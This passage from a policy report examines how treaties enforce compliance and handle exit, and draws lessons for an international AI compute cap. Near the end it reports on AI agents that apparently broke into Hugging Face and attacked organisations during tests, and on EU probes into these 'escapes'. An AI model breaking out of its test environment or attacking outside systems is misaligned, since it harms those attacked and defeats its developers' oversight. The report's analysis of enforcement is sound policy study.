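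| What states report having | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any implementing law | 142 | 166 |
| A law covering all the initial measures | 107 | 130 |
| Criminal law that fully covers citizens' acts abroad | 122 | 132 |
| Full legal powers for inspectors to enter plants | 95 | 118 |

Many parties have no plants to inspect, so they do not need the powers in the last row. All the figures are based on governments' own reports, and some states have reported weaker laws than they did a year earlier, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping.

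The convention's parties are even slower to update their laws. In November 2019 they agreed to add new chemicals to the most tightly controlled list, including the Novichok type of nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018. The change bound every party from June 2020. Five years later, only 82 states had updated their national laws to implement it, and another 12 were working on it.

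The delay depends partly on how each country drafted its law. Some laws refer to the treaty's list, so a change to the list can take effect automatically. Others copy the list into a statute or regulation, which legislators or regulators then have to amend. A compute cap would probably need revising more often than a list of poisons because training methods improve. A national law that referred to "the cap currently in force under the treaty" would not need amending each time, although some legislatures may refuse to give an international body that much power.

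A statute may also not match the treaty. The United States joined the convention in April 1997 but did not pass its implementing act until October 1998, and inspections of private American plants began only in 2000. The act lets the President refuse an inspection that he thinks may threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain. A government with a leading AI company would have an obvious reason to want the same exception for data centres.

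Countries still improve their laws decades after joining. Vietnam, a party since 1998, passed a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction on 23 August 2026, to take effect in July 2027 (Việt Nam News, *National Assembly passes law on preventing proliferation of weapons of mass destruction*). The law turns rules that had been in a government decree into statute. The defence minister said this would help Vietnam fully meet its treaty obligations, but the draft added no new licensing, declaration or inspection requirements (Việt Nam News, *Legislators weigh WMD non-proliferation law to help with global integration*).

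### What research finds about better implementation

Most of the research concerns human rights courts, and none of it is experimental, because researchers cannot randomly assign good judges or competent ministries to governments.

In *Courts Resisting Courts* (2011), Alexandra Huneeus sorted the Inter-American Court's orders by the institutions that had to carry them out. States complied most with orders that the executive could complete alone, and much less with those that also needed judges or prosecutors to act. The orders also differ in difficulty, which weakens the comparison.

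Laurence Helfer and Erik Voeten found, in *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change* (2014), that a European Court judgment against one country on the rights of gay or transgender people made other European countries more likely to change similar laws. The effect was strongest where public acceptance was lowest and either national judges could use the European Court's rulings to strike down a statute or the government was not ideologically opposed. Judges with that power can act when elected politicians find it too politically risky. The study covers only one subject, though, and the countries it measured were responding to a ruling against another country.

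Administrative capacity also matters. Dia Anagnostou and Alina Mungiu-Pippidi (2014) compared how nine European countries handled judgments against them and concluded that effective government and a good legal infrastructure explained much of the difference. Nine countries are too few to separate the effect of capacity from that of wealth or the age of a democracy. Romania's experience also suggests that capacity matters, but it is a single case. Its coordination improved, and the number of judgments pending against it fell by 124 in 2025, the largest drop of any member state, according to the Council of Europe's *Widespread progress implementing European Court of Human Rights rulings, but challenges remain*.

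The evidence on parliamentary committees comes mainly from case studies. *Parliaments and the European Court of Human Rights* (Alice Donald and Philip Leach, 2016) examined five countries and found that a committee that tracks judgments can make ministers explain delays and keep a reform on the agenda. Such a committee cannot create a majority for a reform, however. The British Parliament's human rights committee, among the best known in Europe, repeatedly criticised the delay over Hirst without ending it.

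In *Domestic Politics and International Human Rights Tribunals* (2014), Courtney Hillebrecht uses statistics and country studies to argue that compliance usually needs a coalition of executives, legislators and judges, each with their own reasons to act. An international ruling can give such a coalition an argument and a deadline, but in the British case no majority supported compliance.

### Telling inability from refusal

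Jones does not count a state as non-compliant if it tried in good faith and could not carry out the judgment. This is a fair way to assign blame, but the other parties learn little from it about their safety, because a dangerous training run continues whether a minister refuses to stop it or lacks the power to.

The Council of Europe separates judgments that need mostly will and organisation from those that need money or reform of deep-rooted problems. This distinction matters when choosing a response to non-compliance. Releasing one prisoner belongs in the first group. In December 2019, the European Court of Human Rights called for Türkiye to free Osman Kavala, a businessman and activist, and the Committee of Ministers raised his case at every meeting in 2025. Türkiye still held him at the end of that year, and training officials would not have changed that.

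Many of the states without chemical weapons laws seem more unable than unwilling to pass them. Of the 27, 25 had told the OPCW that they had a draft law, although some drafts had been stuck for years. Governments complain of staff shortages, high turnover and lost records. The OPCW responds by reviewing drafts, pairing officials from different countries and lobbying senior politicians. These methods suit the problem but work slowly, and a government that leaves a draft untouched for a decade starts to seem unwilling to pass it.

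Governments also have reason to say they cannot comply with a ruling. In 2007 the ICJ ordered Serbia to hand over people accused of genocide, including the fugitive general Ratko Mladić, and for years Serbian officials said they could not find him. The European Union made Serbia's progress towards membership depend on his capture. Serbia arrested him in May 2011 and became a candidate for membership the following March. The prospect of membership probably improved the search, though the police may simply have been lucky.

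When a state cannot comply with a ruling, a lack of legal power is the easiest cause to prevent, because a treaty can require members to have that power in advance. British governments normally pass the necessary legislation before they ratify a treaty. An AI treaty could require every member to do the same, and to prove that a named official has the legal power to enter a data centre and stop a training run within days, even if a regional government or the company objects. A state that met this requirement and still let the run continue could no longer claim that it lacked the legal power to stop it.

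## Penalties for a state that stays and disobeys

Advice and money do little when a government could comply with a ruling but refuses. The other members must then decide whether to penalise it, within the limits set by the treaty. The table lists the main penalties from mildest to most severe, with one legal basis for each.

| Penalty | Example of a legal basis | Who imposes it | What can stop it |
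|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | European Convention on Human Rights, Article 46 | Committee of Ministers, with a court finding | Too few votes to go back to the court |
| Loss of votes | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XII | Conference of all parties | Lack of a two-thirds majority |
| Fines | Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, Article 260 | EU Court of Justice | The European Commission's decision not to sue |
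| Retaliation | World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute rules, Article 22 | The state that won, with WTO permission | An appeal that nobody can hear |
| Referral to the Security Council | IAEA statute, Article XII | The IAEA Board refers, the Council acts | A veto |
| Expulsion | Statute of the Council of Europe, Article 8 | Committee of Ministers | Lack of a two-thirds majority |

### Publicity and the Kavala case

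The European human rights system relies mainly on publicity. If a state refuses to carry out a judgment, two-thirds of the Committee of Ministers can ask the European Court of Human Rights to rule that the state has broken its duty to comply. If the court agrees, it sends the case back to the Committee to consider what to do next, but Article 46 does not provide for a fine.

The Committee has used these infringement proceedings twice. It started the first in December 2017 against Azerbaijan, which was holding the opposition politician Ilgar Mammadov. Azerbaijan released him in August 2018, before the court had ruled. The second concerned Osman Kavala, and Türkiye still holds him. The main steps were:

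- **December 2019.** The court ordered Kavala's immediate release.
- **February 2020.** A Turkish court acquitted him over the 2013 Gezi Park protests, but the authorities detained him on other allegations before he could leave prison.
- **February 2022.** The Committee began infringement proceedings.
- **April 2022.** After a retrial, a Turkish court sentenced him to life without parole for attempting to overthrow the government.
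- **July 2022.** The European court found that Türkiye had breached its duty to comply with the 2019 judgment.
- **August 2026.** The court ruled against Türkiye a third time, by 15 votes to 2. The European Court of Human Rights (2026) said that Türkiye must release Kavala at the earliest possible date and that his conviction was to be regarded as null and void.

Türkiye's justice ministry called the third judgment biased, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Amnesty urges European action on Kavala, says Turkey’s defiance threatens rights system*. On 13 October an Istanbul court unanimously refused to release or retry Osman Kavala. It reasoned that the European court is not a court of appeal and that weighing evidence is up to national judges, as Ekonomim's *Osman Kavala'nın yeniden yargılanma talebi reddedildi* (2026) reports. Another Istanbul court rejected his appeal in November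 because Türkiye's Constitutional Court had not yet decided a separate application. The European judges had already dismissed that argument in August, citing the Constitutional Court's delays, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026).

In September the Committee gave Türkiye until 14 October to report what it was doing. Stockholm Center for Freedom explains that the deadline was for this information, not for Kavala's release. The Committee announced no new sanction, but it decided to consider further action by its December meeting, according to the Council of Europe's *H46-39 Kavala v. Türkiye (Application No. 28749/18)* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye* (2026), several rights groups say the Council of Europe has yet to take meaningful action.

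The two cases fit the idea that publicity works when a government does not much mind complying. Azerbaijan could free Mammadov with little political damage. For Türkiye's government, releasing Kavala would mean accepting that it had prosecuted him to silence him.

### Syria's lost votes

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members suspend a state's rights if the state ignores a request to correct a breach. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council makes the request, and the conference of all parties then votes on the suspension. No state has a veto in either body.

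Syria joined the convention in 2013 to avert Western military strikes, after a suspected sarin attack killed more than 1,000 people near Damascus. It gave up the weapons it declared. Investigators later concluded that President Bashar al-Assad's government had concealed part of its programme and obstructed inspections, according to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). The Security Council decided in 2013 to impose measures if Syria did not comply, but Russia and China vetoed a sanctions resolution in February 2017.

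The OPCW's members turned to a penalty they could impose without the UN Security Council. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the facilities used for three attacks in March 2017. Syria did not, and on 21 April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office. No member had lost its vote before.

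Assad's government still did not fully declare its chemical weapons in the three and a half years before rebels overthrew it in December 2024. Its successor let inspectors in from February 2025. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets had been found, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal from 67 states. It also approved a plan for verifying the destruction of chemical agents at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus (TASS's *OPCW reinstates Syria’s rights under Chemical Weapons Convention*). Syria regained its full rights before it had finished destroying its old weapons.

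The suspension gave the new government something to regain by cooperating. But it also wanted to distance itself from Assad's crimes, and would probably have admitted inspectors anyway. Assad's government, which used the weapons, had not changed its policy after losing its votes.

### Daily fines in the European Union

The EU Court of Justice can fine a member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally has to win one case showing that the state broke EU law and then a second showing that it failed to comply with the first judgment. The judges can then order a lump sum, a penalty for each day of further delay, or both. They set the amount according to how serious the breach is, how long it has lasted and what the state can afford.

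Greece was the first state to pay a fine for disobeying a ruling of the Court. The Court had ruled against it in 1992 over an illegal waste dump in Crete, and in July 2000 it fined Greece €20,000 a day. Greece closed the dump the following year, after paying about €5 million.

The Court can also attach daily fines to provisional measures, so a state can be fined within months. In May 2021 it ordered Poland to stop mining coal at Turów while it considered a Czech complaint about groundwater. Poland kept mining, and in September the Court fined it €500,000 a day. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted about €68.5 million from EU money due to Poland. Mining continued throughout, and the two governments settled in February 2022, with Poland paying compensation.

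Poland conceded more in another case. In October 2021 the Court fined it €1 million a day for keeping a chamber that disciplined judges. Poland abolished the chamber in July 2022, and in April 2023 the Court halved the daily fine because Poland had complied in part. The fines totaled more than €500 million. They may not have been the main reason for Poland's partial compliance, because the EU was also withholding tens of billions of euros in recovery funds over the same dispute.

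The Commission can collect these fines because it pays member states large sums each year. An AI agency would need a similar way to collect, such as a deposit that each member paid on joining. The fines would also need to be much larger. At €1 million a day, a government that let a forbidden training run continue for three months would owe about €90 million, which a country competing for a lead in AI might pay willingly.

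### Retaliation in trade disputes

The WTO lets the winner of a dispute penalise a loser that does not comply, usually by raising tariffs, but cannot impose fines itself. If the loser has not complied by the end of a reasonable period, the two sides first discuss compensation. If they cannot agree, the winner may ask permission to withdraw trade benefits worth as much as the continuing breach costs it. Arbitrators settle any dispute about the amount. The members must then grant permission unless all of them, including the winner, agree to refuse, so the loser cannot block it.

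The threat of retaliation alone has been enough to make a state change its rules. In December 2015 arbitrators allowed Canada to retaliate against the United States by about C$1.05 billion a year, and Mexico by about US$228 million a year, over American rules on labelling the origin of meat. Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork within two weeks, before either country had raised a tariff.

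Permission to retaliate is worth much less to a small country. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators set its losses at $21 million a year. Tariffs on American goods would mainly have raised the price of imports for Antiguans. In 2013 the WTO let Antigua suspend protection for American copyrights and patents instead, but it has not done so, and the United States has not lifted the restrictions.

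Since December 2019 a losing state has also been able to avoid retaliation altogether by appealing. The WTO cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, and its Appellate Body needs three judges to hear one. The United States blocked new appointments, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers, until too few remained. Appeals now stay pending, and the winner never gets permission to retaliate. Indonesia appealed in December 2022, after the EU won a ruling against Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports. The EU, China and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

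Retaliation under these rules applies only to violations that continue past the deadline, so a state that breaks the rules for two years and stops in time faces no penalty for those two years. This works for trade, where ending a tariff restores most of what the other side wanted, but it would work badly for a compute cap, because the state would keep the model it had trained while over the cap.

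### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The IAEA's statute and its safeguards agreements set out how a finding by inspectors can become a binding order:

1. Inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors.
2. The Board decides by simple majority whether the state is in non-compliance, and calls on it to put the matter right. It can also act on a report that inspectors were unable to verify that no nuclear material had gone astray.
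3. The Board reports the state to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The IAEA can also cut off its own technical aid to the state and suspend its membership rights.
4. The Security Council decides whether to take up the matter. This is a procedural vote, which needs nine members in favour and which nobody can veto.
5. The Council votes on a resolution that demands something of the state or imposes sanctions. A single permanent member can stop the process here.

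Syria's case got as far as the fourth step. Israel had bombed a building in eastern Syria in 2007, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it was very likely an undeclared nuclear reactor. The Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the Council discussed the report in July 2011 but took no action. Russia and China could also veto action on the September 2026 referral of Iran.

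The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran got around this problem. The Security Council had suspended its sanctions on Iran, and Resolution 2231 provided that they would return 30 days after a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto a continued suspension, and so ensure that the sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China declared the step invalid and said they would not apply the sanctions. Using the veto this way can therefore make the return of sanctions legally automatic, but states may still refuse to apply them. All five permanent members also had to accept the mechanism in advance, which is much easier before anyone knows which state it will be used against.

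### Judgments of the International Court of Justice

Article 94 of the UN Charter requires states to comply with ICJ decisions and lets the winning state turn to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary", recommend or decide on measures. The drafters feared that an ignored judgment could cause a new political crisis, but they left the Council free to do nothing. According to *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025), the Council has never used this power.

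The veto is the main reason, as Nicaragua found in 1986. The Charter requires a state to abstain from some Council votes on its own disputes, but not from votes under Article 94. The article's enforcement paragraph also refers only to a "judgment", so lawyers disagree about whether it covers provisional measures, which states ignore more often than judgments.

Garay and colleagues want other states to enforce rulings. Some duties, such as the duty not to commit genocide, are owed to every state or to every party to a treaty. This is why The Gambia could sue Myanmar over crimes against people who were not Gambian. Garay and colleagues argue that when the ICJ finds a breach of such a duty, any state to which the duty is owed may respond.

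The argument's bolder claim is that the duty to comply with all other judgments is itself owed to every state, even though a judgment binds only the parties to the case. International law forbids states to settle disputes by force, so they need a peaceful alternative, and the ICJ is the main one. A state that ignores a judgment damages that alternative for everybody. If so, any state could take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts, such as suspending a treaty with the offender, that become lawful because they aim to end a breach.

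The proposals range from action by individual states to coordination through the General Assembly. UN bodies could support a judgment in their own work or deny the disobedient state some benefits of membership. Members could refuse to elect its candidates to the Court, suspend it from the UN, or expel it.

Some of these proposals would still need the Security Council's support. Under the Charter, the General Assembly can suspend or expel a member only on the Council's recommendation, which a permanent member can veto. The veto does not apply to ICJ elections, in which a candidate needs a majority in both the Assembly and the Council. Russia's candidate lost in November 2023, leaving the Court without a Russian judge for the first time. States did not have to explain their votes. Russia continued to ignore the Court's order to suspend its invasion of Ukraine.

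The legal argument is also contested. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility let any state demand an end to a breach of a duty owed to all, but deliberately left open whether states not injured by the breach may take countermeasures. The objections that Garay and colleagues address include a conflict with the Charter's text, the risk of chaos and the advantage countermeasures would give powerful states. The last seems the most serious, because a large economy can hurt a small one by suspending a trade treaty, while a small one can do little to the United States or China. Even where a countermeasure is permitted, its usefulness depends on how many governments are willing to accept the losses it would cause them.

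### Expulsion

Expulsion is the heaviest penalty an organisation can impose on its own authority, but it ends most of the organisation's influence over the state. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for invading Finland. The Soviet Union fought on and annexed Finnish territory the following March. The Council of Europe's expulsion of Russia in 2022 did not stop the invasion of Ukraine either, and Russians lost the right to bring new violations to the European Court of Human Rights.

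Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits expelling a party from the OPCW. The rule is sensible, because expelling a state from a weapons treaty would release it from inspection. An AI treaty would face the same difficulty, since the state that the others most wanted to punish would usually be the one they most wanted to keep inspecting.

### Whether penalties drive states out

Greece in 1969 is the clearest case of a state leaving to avoid a penalty. A military government had seized power there two years earlier, and the European human rights commission had found that it practised torture. On 12 December 1969, as the Council of Europe's ministers met to vote on suspending Greece, its foreign minister announced that the country was leaving. Greece returned in 1974, after the military government fell.

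A state may also threaten to leave unless the others lift a penalty. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly took away the Russian delegation's voting rights in April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Russia boycotted the assembly, stopped paying its contributions in 2017 and hinted that it might leave. In June 2019 the assembly restored the voting rights, although Russia still held Crimea.

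Japan's exit from the International Whaling Commission is harder to interpret. The commission has banned commercial whaling since the 1980s, but its treaty lets members kill whales for research. In March 2014, in a case brought by Australia, the ICJ ruled by 12 votes to 4 that Japan's Antarctic hunt was not for scientific research and ordered Japan to end that programme. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In October 2015 it excluded disputes over marine life from its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction, and two months later it began the new programme that led Webb to conclude that Japan had not complied with the judgment.

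Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the commission, and its membership ended on 30 June 2019. Nobody had penalised it for the new hunt in the nearly five years between the judgment and the announcement. Two more recent decisions are likelier to have prompted the withdrawal. In September 2018 the commission voted 41 to 27 to reject Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling. The next month a committee of the treaty on trade in endangered species found that Japan had broken the treaty's rules by landing sei whale meat from the North Pacific. Japan said it was leaving because the commission would never accept commercial whaling.

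The judgment may still have contributed to Japan's decision to leave, by making it harder to defend the hunt as research. But Japan had wanted to resume commercial whaling for decades and had threatened to leave before Australia sued. After leaving, it stopped whaling in the Antarctic and hunted in its own waters, so Japan's exit gave Australia the result it had sought in court.

Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate agreement, before the protocol's enforcement body could rule that it had missed its emissions target. Canada had promised that its average emissions from 2008 to 2012 would be 6 percent below their 1990 level, but its 2009 emissions were about 17 percent above that level. It gave notice on 15 December 2011, and its withdrawal took effect a year later, 16 days before the target period ended. The enforcement body could judge a shortfall only after that period.

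The environment minister, Peter Kent, estimated that if Canada stayed, it would have to spend about C$14 billion on emission credits from abroad to meet its target. The penalty for missing the target was a deduction from the state's emission allowance in the next period, not a fine. The deduction was 1.3 times the excess, so a country 100 million tonnes over its limit would lose 130 million tonnes. But Canada had already said it would accept no target for the next period, so it would have had no allowance to reduce.

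Canada therefore left more to avoid the cost of complying, or the embarrassment of an official finding, than to avoid the penalty. Its government had said for years that the target was unreachable, and it also objected that the protocol set no limits for the United States, which had never joined, or for China. All of these motives favored leaving, so the timing does not show which mattered most. It does show that the government knew when the period would end and acted in time.

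These examples cannot show how often penalties drive states out, because each involves a state that left or threatened to. Türkiye, Poland, Syria under Assad and the United States in its trade disputes all faced penalties or findings of breach and stayed. The undated draft paper *Exit from intergovernmental organizations* notes the same problem in statistical studies of exit, where many governments disagree sharply with an organisation and never leave it. It argues that a government's decision depends on whether it expects opposition at home to leaving. That fits Japan, where the main parties supported whaling, but one case is weak support for a general rule.

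A better test would take similar members of the same organisation, some facing a penalty and others not, and compare how many in each group left. Even that would miss Canada's case, because Canada withdrew before the enforcement body could rule on its emissions and would be counted as a member that never faced a penalty.

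## Exit and binding decisions in AI law and draft AI treaties

Canada could time its exit from the Kyoto Protocol because the protocol fixed the notice period in advance. Anyone writing binding rules for AI has to decide how a state may leave, who settles disputes, and who must comply with a decision.

The European Union's AI Act is in force, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI is the only binding international treaty on the subject, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

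The others are proposals from researchers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a short draft treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, wrote a longer one. It appears as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends terms but does not include a full draft. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that would refuse to break a treaty.

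| Text | How a state leaves | Who settles disputes | Whom decisions bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only by leaving the EU, two years after notice unless the two sides set another date | EU courts | Companies directly, and member states through court rulings |
| Council of Europe convention | At any time, without a reason, on about three months' notice | The parties, by negotiation | Nobody; a conference of the parties makes recommendations |
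| Miotti's draft | Extraordinary events, six months' notice with reasons | The parties, by negotiation | Nobody, until the parties create an agency |
| The Institute's draft | Extraordinary events, twelve months' notice, surrender or disabling of large chip clusters | A dispute process within the treaty | Member states, which must stop training runs that the agency pauses |
| Finke's proposal | Five-year term; earlier for extraordinary events, on four months' notice | Left open | Nobody; the parties must accept a new organisation's proposals |
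| Treaty-following AI | As the chosen treaty provides | The agent in the first instance, possibly a special tribunal | The agent, which refuses to act |

### The EU's powers over AI companies

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in all 27 member states without needing national laws to implement it. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of training computation, poses such a risk. Companies that supply these models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents.

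The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists its main powers. The office can demand documents from a company. If the company's response is insufficient, or if the office's scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It can then order the company to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

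These decisions bind companies directly, so they avoid most of the steps at which the order to country A could fail. A company can ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The decision stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it, and they can cancel, lower or raise a fine.

However, the Act regulates products on the market. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, and it excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A company based outside Europe can also avoid the Commission's orders by not supplying the EU. It would lose European sales but would not have to give notice to anyone.

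### Leaving the Act means leaving the Union

An EU member state can withdraw from the AI Act only by leaving the EU under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, which requires notice but no reason. EU law stops applying to the state when a withdrawal agreement enters into force or, failing that, two years after the notice, unless all the governments involved agree to extend that period. The Court of Justice held in 2018 that a state may revoke its notice without the other states' consent before it leaves.

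A state's legal obligations can continue after it withdraws, as the British exit from the EU shows. The United Kingdom gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, but under the withdrawal agreement EU law continued to apply to it until the end of that year. For four years after that, the Commission could still sue it in the Court of Justice over breaches from before 2021.

A state would gain little by leaving the EU to escape the AI Act. Its AI companies would still have to follow the Act for any model they supplied to the EU, as American companies do, and its government would lose its vote on EU law.

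### Missing national authorities

The Act gives national authorities much of the remaining work, such as enforcing its bans against most AI systems. By 2 August 2025, each member state had to name at least one market surveillance authority to police AI systems in use or on sale, and at least one notifying authority to approve the bodies that check high-risk systems.

Most governments missed the deadline. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In June, nine states had both kinds of authority, twelve had made partial progress and six had neither, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the law.

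By November, eleven EU member states had finished naming their authorities. The Commission confirmed, in a report by the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos, that Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had named none and that another ten states had made choices that still needed formal approval. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start infringement proceedings against the governments that were late. Such proceedings can end in fines, but that prospect had not made these governments meet the deadline.

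The gap matters less for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises itself, than for rules such as the ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026. National authorities share its enforcement with the AI Office, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Victims can also go directly to court, which helps in a country that still has no authority.

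### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

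The summer's incidents presented a more difficult case, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called a first test of the rules. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission asked both companies about the incidents in October and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

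In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission had penalised neither company.

The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the EU would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market.

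The Commission can cite the text of Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to reduce risks from development as well as from sale and use. But if the exemption for testing prevails, the Act will do little to prevent the danger that a compute cap is meant to address, which can arise before anyone sells the model.

Limited staff and political pressure may also limit enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump responded to an €890 million fine on Google under a different EU law by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and warning that it would face consequences. Although the United States is outside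 the EU, it can put pressure on the Commission, as it has done with the ICC.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Parties must make sure uses of AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 35 lets a party leave at any time by notifying the Council's Secretary General, without giving a reason. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a state whose notice arrived on 10 March would be out on 1 July.

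No court enforces the convention. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about its meaning must negotiate or use another peaceful method of their choice. The follow-up body, a Conference of the Parties, can recommend how to interpret and apply the text and help settle disputes. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. The conference cannot order a state to do anything, so a party could ignore it without leaving the convention.

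The duties concerning frontier companies are also loose. Governments may apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option when it signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The convention does not cover national defence, and covers research on unreleased systems only where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds that signing the convention creates no obligation aimed specifically at general-purpose models.

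The convention enters into force about three months after five parties, including three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It had 18 signatories in December 2025, according to CADE's *Bosnia and Herzegovina signs Council of Europe’s AI Framework Convention* (2025), and Armenia and Albania signed in the first half of 2026. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). A month later, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still showed no date of entry into force for the EU, which suggests that too few others had ratified.

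The EU's ratification also limits exit for its member states, because treaties that the EU concludes bind them under EU law. Once the convention is in force, France or Poland could not leave it separately while the EU remained a party. The United Kingdom, which signed for itself, could ratify and then leave in little more than three months.

### The 2023 compute-cap draft

Andrea Miotti wrote the 2023 draft at Conjecture, an AI company. The draft would ban the development and use of AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. Its extraordinary-events clause, in Article XIII, closely follows the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

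The draft's exit clause differs from the nuclear treaty's in two ways. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, not three, and Miotti does not explain why. Notice goes only to the depositary, the UN Secretary-General, and not to the Security Council. This omission seems odd, because the draft elsewhere requires members to report suspected work on highly dangerous AI to the Council, and a government's announcement that it was about to leave would be at least as urgent.

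The draft creates no body that can issue binding decisions. Members that disagree must consult each other and settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means. All members also promise to negotiate in good faith on creating an agency that would verify compliance and adjust the limits. Until they succeed, one state could accuse another of breaking the cap and no neutral body could decide whether it had, as happened under the INF Treaty.

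One clause requires each member to develop an emergency plan for halting a dangerous training run and to test it regularly. Many treaties leave such planning to national governments. A member that had complied with the clause could not easily claim that it lacked the means to stop a company.

The treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it. That makes it easy to start, but two countries without any frontier developer could bring it into force while the United States and China stayed out. The draft also sets no special duties for a state that has left, so the state could lawfully begin a training run above the cap the day after its notice period ended.

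### The Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft also bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That is a tenth of the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so the draft would forbid models that the EU only regulates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the Institute's paper version of the proposal, estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the computation the ban would allow.

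The Institute's draft, unlike Miotti's, would immediately create an International Superintelligence Agency. Members would have to report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it starts. If monitoring showed worrying capabilities or behaviour, the agency could order a pause, and the member would have to make the company responsible comply.

The website version gives the agency a 15-seat Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat, and a conference of all the treaty's members elects the other ten. The agency's director-general can change the computation limits immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless a majority of the council members present and voting approves it. No member has a veto. A meeting requires at least ten members, so six votes could be enough to confirm a lower limit over American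 and Chinese objections.

The council in the paper version starts with only the United States and China and may add others later. Scher and colleagues argue that a smaller group can change the agreement faster, and that power over it should reflect who leads in AI. The two versions would therefore give a government different reasons to want an exit right, because even a great power can lose a vote in the 15-seat council, while each member of a two-member council could presumably block the other.

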